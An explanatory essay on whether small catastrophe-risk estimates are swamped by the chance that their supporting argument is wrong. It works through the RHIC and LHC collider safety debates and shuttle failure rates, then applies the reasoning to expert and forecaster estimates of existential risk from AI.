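# Should tiny catastrophe estimates be swamped by the chance that the argument is wrong?

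## How physicists argued that colliders would not destroy the Earth

A scientific report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, while the chance that the report contains a serious mistake is far higher. Which of those two numbers should readers use to judge how worried to be?

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning should dominate a tiny estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Their test case was the long dispute over the safety of particle colliders, which smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together so that physicists can see what comes out. Around 1999, and again around 2008, some people feared that a new collider would make something that consumed the planet. Physicists answered with very small risk estimates and with arguments that contained no numbers.

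The most quoted figure in the debate is a risk bound, meaning a level that, according to some argument, the risk does not exceed. This differs from a probability estimate, which is a best guess at how likely something is. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) provides the bound, which works out at 2 in 100 million for ten years of running a collider on Long Island. The real risk could be anywhere from zero to that figure.

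The usual way to weigh a risk at this upper limit is to calculate its expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so a 2-in-100-million chance of killing them all would be equivalent to 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120 expected deaths. In reality, either everyone would die or, almost certainly, no one would, but the figure allows a comparison with ordinary hazards. Much of the dispute was about whether that comparison is fair.

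### Strange matter on Long Island

The Long Island machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which collides gold nuclei. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a legal scholar's history of the affair, traces the scare to July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether RHIC might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible but added, more or less as an afterthought, that RHIC might make strangelets.

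A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of nuclear matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If it were positively charged, it would be harmless, because it would attract electrons and behave like an ordinary nucleus. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might absorb them. In the worst case, it would grow, sink to the centre of the Earth and keep absorbing matter until the whole planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

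Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to assess the risk. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, appeared in 1999 and was revised in 2000. It relies mostly on theory. For a disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to matter, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision of gold nuclei would have to be able to produce such a lump. The physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely. They also thought strangelets would be harder to make at RHIC's energies than at those of older machines, which had already run without incident.

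Their second argument was based on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. If high-energy collisions could set off a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have done so long ago. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei had struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon. The same reasoning gave an even smaller number for the fear that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state and destroy everything. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the region of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC planned 2 × 10¹¹, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of RHIC causing such a catastrophe.

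For strangelets, though, the argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary nucleus, so the products fly off at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet at that speed would probably break up against other nuclei before it could slow down and start absorbing matter. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, their momenta cancel, and the product may be left almost at rest. The Moon's survival of all those impacts may therefore be only weak evidence that RHIC is safe.

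To address this problem, Dar and colleagues considered the occasional head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift into a gas cloud, end up inside a newborn star and convert it to strange matter, causing an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. If strangelets cause fewer than half of these, at most one collision in 10¹⁹ can produce a slow strangelet. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so its chance of producing one would be at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

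Even this bound does not cover a strangelet that decays after a little more than a ten-millionth of a second. Jaffe and colleagues reported that such a strangelet would vanish before it reached any star, yet might live long enough to do damage on Long Island. Their own bounds on the risk, based on the Moon's survival, ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ for ten years of collider operation, depending on how pessimistic the assumption about strangelet formation is.

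### Kent's objection

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) disputed the claim that the bounds alone were reassuring enough. Kent did not dispute the theory, and wrote that if current physics is right, the risk is precisely zero.

When a bound on the risk is all we have, Kent asks whether the experiment should go ahead if the risk were known to be exactly that high. The bound of Dar and colleagues would then mean 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound from the Moon would mean 60,000. No government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. On the usual assumption that people are averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number for certain.

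Kent then compared the figures with British policy on radioactive waste, which limits the risk of killing roughly five people to one in a million per year. If the limit shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, the tolerable risk of killing six billion people is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if the future generations who would never live are also counted.

Some of the reassurances were also wrong. Dar and colleagues had concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But their upper bound on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which adds up to one over 500 million years, so the bound is compatible with RHIC very probably destroying the Earth in that time. The 1999 version of the Brookhaven report said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

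In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how good physicists came to write that. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have met at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets by now, and its chance of surviving them would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its survival seems to show that RHIC is safe. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would drop to one, and the Moon's chance of survival would rise to e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The Moon's existence, though overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster, is therefore almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

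After Kent complained, the Brookhaven authors withdrew their claim of a "comfortable margin" and the statement that the result of Dar and colleagues was a factor of 10⁸ below what safety required. In the revised version, they do not say what level of risk is acceptable, and they concede that all the empirical bounds would be useless if strangelets had unlucky enough properties. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, describes this concession as a considerable shift of ground. They kept their conclusion but now based it on theory. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

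De Rújula rejected the arithmetic, calling it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, discussed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The 10⁻¹⁵ standard is open to dispute, and Kent granted that weighing the benefits of research might relax it. The narrower claim that these bounds were not enough to establish safety by themselves is very hard to dispute, and the Brookhaven authors in effect conceded it.

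### Black holes at CERN

The 1999 report dealt with black holes in passing. It argued that gravity in RHIC's collisions was so many orders of magnitude too weak that a dangerous accelerator was, for the foreseeable future, "a pipe dream". Johnson recounts that in 2001 two pairs of physicists, Steven Giddings with Scott Thomas and Savas Dimopoulos with Greg Landsberg, pointed out that gravity becomes far stronger at short distances if space has extra hidden dimensions. On these theories, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building, might make a black hole every second. The 1999 assurance had assumed three dimensions of space and one of time.

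CERN's next safety report, in 2003, accepted that the LHC might make black holes but said they would evaporate at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation, and that smaller ones do so faster. Nearly all physicists believe this, but nobody had observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the idea, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that the LHC's critics had missed the point, and that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate. Still, evaporation no longer seemed enough to support the whole safety case.

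In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that black holes do not evaporate. They first listed the conditions that must all hold before their calculations are needed. Extra dimensions must exist and take a form that brings black holes within the LHC's reach. Hawking's prediction of evaporation must be wrong, and so must the more general quantum-mechanical principle that a heavy object decays unless a conservation law prevents it. The black holes must also lose their electric charge without evaporating, although similar physics drives both processes. This last condition matters because charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. Neutral ones could pass straight through, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun does not show that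 neutral black holes are harmless.

Suppose all of that happens. Giddings and Mangano then add three layers of safety.

The first argument is that a black hole would grow slowly. A newborn black hole is far smaller than an atom, so it rarely comes close enough to matter to absorb it. Its growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar four-dimensional form. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), the black hole would not become dangerous before the Sun dies. The minimum time is around 100 billion years if space and time have eight or more dimensions in total, but it can be tens of thousands of years if they have six, which is too short to be reassuring.

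The evidence against fast growth comes from white dwarfs, burnt-out stars so dense that they would stop even a fast-moving neutral black hole. Any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would consume a white dwarf much more quickly, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out every scenario in which the changeover distance is greater than about 15 ångströms, so the two arguments overlap comfortably. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the star.

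The third layer of the argument uses neutron stars, which are even denser. Cosmic rays should have left black holes in them too, unless the highest-energy rays are mostly heavy nuclei and cosmic neutrinos are also missing or behave oddly.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected within weeks. According to Johnson, Plaga made two arguments. First, he used an alternative model in which a black hole hardly radiates while it is small, then begins releasing energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second. Second, he questioned the minimum black hole size that Giddings and Mangano had assumed, since smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Plaga argued that there was a residual risk, without predicting a disaster, and suggested raising the LHC's energy in small steps.

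Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on Claimed Risk from Metastable Black Holes*, answered Plaga's energy argument. They said Plaga had used the four-dimensional relation between a black hole's mass and its radius in a range where it does not hold. With the right relation, the power output is about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times smaller than Plaga's figure. Plaga denied the inconsistency, but the reply looks decisive because the relation Plaga used would make the black hole at least 10¹⁵ times smaller than Plaga's own scenario requires. Giddings and Mangano did not address the minimum size, and as of 2009 Johnson had found no answer from CERN on it.

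### The case for theory, and who made it

Most particle physicists find the whole exercise somewhat unreal, and their position is stronger than the dispute over bounds makes it look. They believe the Earth is safe because a disaster would require several well-supported pieces of physics to be wrong at once, and wrong in just the direction that makes things dangerous. The astrophysical evidence, including the eight well-chosen white dwarfs, is extra assurance. Jaffe and colleagues observe that the odd assumptions people invent to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds do not make dangerous strangelets more likely at RHIC, and that no bound survives if one allows arbitrarily bad physics. On this view, it is unfair to call the move from Hawking radiation to white dwarfs a retreat, because Giddings and Mangano still defended Hawking radiation at length and also checked what would follow if it failed.

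This seems mostly right. But the "pipe dream" of 1999 also rested on apparently secure physics, and it lasted two years. The mistake did not make anything dangerous, but it lay in an assumption so natural that the report did not flag it, and a careful reader would have had little chance of spotting it.

It therefore matters who does the checking, and Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, strongly criticizes how CERN handled it. The five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report all came from CERN's Theory Division. One of them, Mangano, had written the paper with Giddings that was the foundation of the report, and Giddings already had approval for a visiting post at CERN. John Ellis, another member of the group, told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion".

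The wording also became more certain at each level of review. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the safety group found "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee spoke of "proof". CERN's chief science officer said that officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small. The instruction is understandable, since the public readily mistakes an upper bound for an estimate, but it left outsiders with no number to examine.

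None of this shows an error in the calculations. Ellis may have meant that the cosmic-ray argument always holds. But by CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists do research there. Reviewers who are sure of the answer beforehand are also less likely than others to find a hidden flaw.

### What survival shows

Ellis also gave what a slide in a 2008 talk called "the best answer", which was to switch the machine on, because within weeks everyone would know that the safety group was right. The LHC went on to collide protons at 8 trillion electronvolts in its first run and at 13 trillion from 2015, and the Earth has survived so far. This is evidence against any scenario in which disaster is both quick and likely, but not against the slow ones, because, as Johnson pointed out, a black hole that takes thousands of years to grow would not be noticeable yet. The Earth's survival is also a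 poor test of small probabilities. Someone who thought the yearly risk was 1 in 100 would expect to get through ten years safely about 90 per cent of the time, so ten safe years are only slight evidence against that estimate, and almost none against an estimate of one in a billion.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raised a deeper problem with arguing from survival. Even if catastrophes destroyed most planets, every surviving observer would find their own planet intact, so the Earth's long history cannot by itself show that such events are rare. This weakens the tiny bound on the chance that empty space would collapse, because a collapse that reached the Earth would have left nobody to record it. It does not affect the arguments from supernovae and white dwarfs, since astronomers would survive the death of a distant star and could see it.

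Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement bound meant to avoid this bias. From the ages of planets and the Earth's rather late formation, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that planet-destroying catastrophes from outside causes happen less than once in a billion years. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argues that the derivation contains a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting a given length of time is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer anything about the rate from the Earth's late formation. If this objection is correct, the new bound fails, but the warning about survivors is unaffected.

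## The case that argument failure dominates a tiny estimate

When a physicist works out that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if the working is right. Ord and colleagues built their case on that condition. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The physicist's figure is the internal probability, written P(X|A), which is the chance of X if the argument is sound. Anyone deciding how much to worry needs the overall probability, P(X), which also counts the chance of argument failure, written ¬A. Probability theory ties the two together:

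P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The first term of the sum is the physicist's figure, reduced slightly because the argument may be unsound. The second term is the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if it is.

In their worked example, the internal probability of disaster is 10⁻⁹. The argument looks solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They think the disaster would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and put that probability at one in a thousand as well. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes just under 10⁻⁹ to the overall probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original figure. If the disaster did happen, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

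Now change one number. Keep the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, but suppose the risk if the argument fails is only 10⁻⁸. The second half of the sum drops to 10⁻¹¹ and the overall probability is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁹, so the original estimate was fine as it stood. The chance of a flaw is still a million times larger than the estimate, and it makes almost no difference. (The two halves are about equal when the risk if the argument fails is 10⁻⁶.)

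To show that the chance of a mistake swamps a one-in-a-billion estimate, one needs a view about what would happen if the assumptions were wrong, as well as evidence that mistakes are more common than that. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen. Johnson quotes the physicist Lisa Randall as writing that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much greater. Taken literally, that is too strong, because it leaves out this question.

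The formula also shows why this worry is specific to tiny estimates. Adding one in 100,000 to a 10 per cent risk makes it 10.001 per cent, a negligible change. But if the argument is that a disaster is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, and all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

### Ways to be wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background science, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculations get numbers out of the model. The argument is sound only if all three are right, so P(A), the probability that it is sound, is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are correct.

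Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was a failure of theory. He calculated from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. His estimate left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. A physicist who left it out today would have a bad model, but Kelvin had no way to know that anything was missing.

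Calculation errors are the simplest kind. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A theory can be false and still be adequate, as Newton's mechanics is for predicting the path of an asteroid. In an earlier blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord had argued that we should distrust the LHC calculations partly because we know current physics is false, since relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together. By the later paper's standard, the physics must also be wrong in a way that matters to the safety question. Ord can fairly reply that the two theories conflict exactly where very small, very dense objects are involved, and that the LHC might make some.

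### How often arguments fail

There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. One study of a large database of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors.

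They then look at the paper by Dar and colleagues that gave the RHIC bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. It takes around 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the bound.

These rates may be too high for a physics argument that many people have checked. The LHC papers received far more attention than an ordinary biomedical article, and Ord and colleagues concede that the hard sciences may make fewer errors. A commenter under Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about the paper, objected that the LHC papers had been heavily scrutinised, while the borrowed rates describe arguments nobody has scrutinised. The second claim is overstated, since most of the retracted papers had been through peer review.

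However, Castle Bravo was hard science done by very good physicists who knew the stakes. Johnson recounts a smaller example from the LHC itself. In 2007 one of its magnet units blew apart in a test because of a design error that four engineering reviews had missed. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, said "we are dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces".

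The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw. Most of the errors in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were slips of rounding and transcription, few of which would overturn a paper's conclusion. If argument failure includes such slips, P(¬A) is high, perhaps one in ten, but the risk given failure is very low because the conclusion usually survives. If it includes only errors that destroy the case for safety, the risk given failure is higher, but the borrowed error rates no longer apply. Either definition works, but multiplying the frequency of harmless slips by the danger of fatal errors mixes the two.

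For a fatal flaw in a long, well-checked physics argument, one in a thousand seems to me a sensible guess.

### A tiny estimate that met the record

The space shuttle is a rare case in which people made a tiny estimate and then flew often enough to check it. After the Challenger accident of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked how likely a flight was to kill its crew. NASA's managers said about 1 in 100,000, and its working engineers said roughly 1 in 100. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer who reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had found that 1 in 25 failed.

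The fleet flew 135 missions, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle*. NASA's *Shuttle Fleet Left Mark in Space, Hearts* recounts that everyone on board died on two of them, Challenger's last flight and Columbia's in 2003. That is about 1 in 68 missions. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been around one in a million. On the engineers' figure, it was about 39 per cent.

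The managers' estimate is a poor test because they had hardly any argument that could fail. Feynman quotes NASA officials reasoning that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Careful estimates are a fairer test, and they did much better. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, judged that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. They also compared a 1975 study's prediction of one core melt per 20,000 years of nuclear reactor operation with the actual worldwide rate up to 2012, which was about one per 5,000.

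The formula shows that argument failure adds to a risk, and the amount it adds need not shrink when the estimate does. An extra one in a million barely changes an estimate of 1 in 20,000, but it is a thousand times larger than an estimate of one in a billion. We therefore can't assume that experts are typically wrong by a factor of five and raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to five in a billion.

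Engineers could also learn from shuttle accidents, whereas nobody would survive to learn from a collider accident that destroyed the planet. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after events such as the two disasters had exposed its main causes.

### The risk if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues next asked how low the risk must be for the LHC to count as safe. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the overall probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the physicists' argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it "overly bold" to go that low without a substantive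 argument.

Yet their own opening example used 0.1 per cent, which passes. It was only an illustration, but it suggests that such numbers are not outlandish.

A physicist could also supply the argument they ask for. A quick disaster would still need suitable extra dimensions, no evaporation, loss of electric charge and fast growth. Suppose someone who has just learned of a serious flaw in the safety case gives each of these four conditions a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it. Their estimate of the risk is then 1 in 10,000, well under the limit.

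One deep mistake about gravity might defeat several of these protections together, so one in ten could be far too low for the later conditions. But Ord and colleagues estimated 1 in 10,000 by imagining similar arguments and asking how many would contain any serious error, and a serious error in one of Giddings and Mangano's three layers usually leaves the others intact. The calculation must therefore account for the extra layers, either through a lower probability of a flaw, if only flaws that defeat every layer count, or through a lower risk given a flaw, if defeating one layer is enough to count.

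So Ord and colleagues are right that a low value for the risk given failure needs defending, but they made the defence look harder than it is. Ord's own overall estimate for the LHC, given in a correction to Ronald Bailey's Reason article *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, that implies a risk given failure of between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and the top of that range is very hard to believe.

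### Back to the prior

Scott Alexander (2010) says in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that when an argument collapses, one should return to roughly what one believed before hearing it, which is called the prior.

Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If a bug has ruined the model and we know nothing else about the race, the incumbent's chance is about 50 per cent. The chance of a bug is much greater than one in a billion, so it accounts for nearly all of the incumbent's chance of losing.

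If we are 99 per cent confident in an argument, there is a 1 per cent chance that we should still hold the prior probability, so the overall probability can't fall below a hundredth of the prior, however small the argument's estimate. Johnson reports that Mangano, speaking at Oxford in 2008, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a white dwarf would survive if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. At 99 per cent confidence, an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ lowers the overall probability no further than 10⁻⁹ would.

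Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist calculation that puts the odds against a living cell arising by chance at 10 to the power of 4,478,296. The arithmetic is probably fine, but it gives the odds for all the parts of a cell falling together at random, which is not how biologists think life began.

But the limit is relative to the prior, which may already be low. In the online discussion that prompted Alexander's essay, everyone put the chance of an LHC disaster below one in a million. If the prior is one in a million and we have only 99 per cent confidence in the safety argument, the overall probability is about 10⁻⁸, which gives 65 expected deaths. That is well below the limit of 1,000, even though the chance of a flaw is a hundred times what Ord and colleagues granted.

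A lottery shows the same thing more clearly. Bob holds one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, so we say his chance of winning is one in a billion. We might be wrong about how the lottery works, since somebody may have rigged it, but we have no more reason to think it was rigged for Bob than for anyone else. His chance if the argument fails is therefore still one in a billion, and his overall chance doesn't change. Alexander gives an exception in a footnote. The organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, it probably has a better than one in a billion chance of happening, and it would account for most of Bob's chance.

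Colliders have no such symmetry, so people have to argue about the prior. In *Small Theories and Large Risks*, Ćirković (2012) argues that people usually underestimate how many improbable theories predict catastrophe with high probability, partly because of cognitive biases and the sociology of science. This is a reason not to set the prior too low.

If the argument fails, the risk is an average over all the ways the world might then be, weighted by their probabilities, so a few dangerous theories can dominate it even if the rest are harmless. Suppose that, given the failure of the standard argument, one rival theory has a 1 per cent chance of being true and implies a 50 per cent chance of disaster. That theory alone contributes 0.5 per cent to the risk, more than three times the limit that Ord and colleagues calculated.

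However, a long list of frightening theories does not make the total probability of catastrophe large. The theories have to share whatever probability is left, and anyone can invent another one. Ćirković thinks there is no simple rule for handling such cases, which seems correct. Physicists have to judge how believable each theory is, as Giddings and Mangano did with Plaga's.

### Objections

A mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Suppose that when an argument is flawed, the true risk is zero half the time and 1 in 500 the other half. The average is still one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues accept that errors may well cancel out for estimates in the middle of the range, and that doubt about the argument lowers the probability when the estimate is extremely high.

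According to Bailey, who was at the Oxford conference, Mangano protested that one could attach Ord's one-in-a-thousand figure to anything. Ord answered that the analysis was only for experiments that threaten human survival. That explains when the extra analysis is worth doing, but the size of the stakes can't change a probability. A better answer is that the chance of a flaw may be similar for all arguments, but the risk given a flaw varies. One of Schneier's commenters imagined publishing a proof that no pink unicorn will impale the author. If 1 in 10,000 papers is wrong, the proof may be wrong too, but a flaw in it wouldn't put the author in danger.

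The argument also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues admit. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is mistaken and the original estimate of 10⁻⁹ should stand, and a 10 per cent chance that their revised figure of 10⁻⁶ is right. The weighted average is about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the original. This is a good reply to someone who doubts the method, but not to someone who accepts it and thinks the risk given failure is 10⁻⁸, because that person never arrives at 10⁻⁶.

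Ord and colleagues argue that although any proof may be flawed, independent arguments shrink the doubt. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, both fail only one time in a million. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a "red" team look for dangers that a "blue" team has missed.

Different safety arguments often fail for related reasons. If two arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, and both collapse without it, then the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000. Adding a third argument that relies on the same assumption doesn't lower that minimum. Reviewers with the same training and employer may also overlook the same problem. Johnson therefore suggests that judges who can't follow the physics should look at how simple the safety argument is, since a long chain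 of reasoning gives the people making it more room to choose convenient assumptions.

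## What argument failure does to low and high AI-risk figures

The two sides in the collider debate shared most of their physics, but there is no agreed theory of advanced AI. Nobody can calculate what a machine much more capable than people would try to do, or how well its makers could control it. Data can't make up for the missing theory either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But that line would describe today's systems, and people are worried about later ones.

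Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people may fail to control. Field also cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent) at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

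A one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal flaw was a sensible guess for a well-checked physics argument, but one in five is a modest guess for an argument about AI. People also dispute how high the risk would be if the AI argument failed. The formula from the collider case still holds, but both of these uncertain inputs are large for AI.

### One in a million

In 2015 a research group published an online calculator for AI risk. The lowest chance of dangerous superintelligence that users could enter was 0.01 per cent, and some readers complained that they wanted one in a million or less. Scott Alexander replied that almost nobody can justify such a low number. When people answer true-or-false questions and put their chance of error at one in a million, they are wrong about 5 per cent of the time. To justify that confidence about the next century of technology, you would have to make a million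 comparable predictions and get only one wrong. Even experts can be wrong about technology they are working on, as Wilbur Wright was when he predicted in 1901, two years before his own first flight, that nobody would fly for fifty years.

Anyone who gives a tiny estimate must also dismiss every route to the event, including ones they never thought of. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that scientists learn to engineer far cleverer people, and a 1 per cent chance that those people then build human-level AI this century. That route alone gives human-level AI a one in 10,000 chance.

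The evidence from quizzes is weaker than it looks, because someone guessing on true-or-false questions gets half of them right. Alexander accepted that one in a million is a fine estimate for a lottery ticket, where we can count the tickets. The argument therefore works best against people who are sure that human-level AI won't arrive. Extinction is a much more specific event, and a low prior for it isn't silly, but nobody has a comparable count from which to calculate its probability.

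In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe. Price was answering a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was doing harm in the present. Price argued that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price offered the rate for commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

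That is a demanding standard. A critic might be 99.9 per cent sure of an argument that AI can't threaten humanity's survival. To put the risk below one in 10 million, that critic must also believe it is under 1 in 10,000 if the argument is wrong, and this second belief seems hard to support while experts disagree this much. But a low bar for taking a risk seriously isn't evidence that the risk is high. Price also set aside the worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that such a rule would forbid almost everything, arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

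### What forecasters and experts say

The best-known low figures come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-range politics and economics. They debated in teams for months, with prizes for good written reasoning. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' was 3 per cent, according to the summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters said one in a million and the experts said 0.02 per cent, which is 200 times as high.

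A follow-up in 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 22 people precisely because they disagreed. After eight weeks of reading and argument the two groups had hardly moved. AI researchers at large are just as divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 of them, published in 2025, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. (Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median was 10 per cent, but thinks they are probably echoing what people have written.)

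The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports on a survey from May and June 2026. They are estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, not for extinction.

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
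| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or similar permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

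Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress on the tournament's short-range questions that have been resolved so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology.

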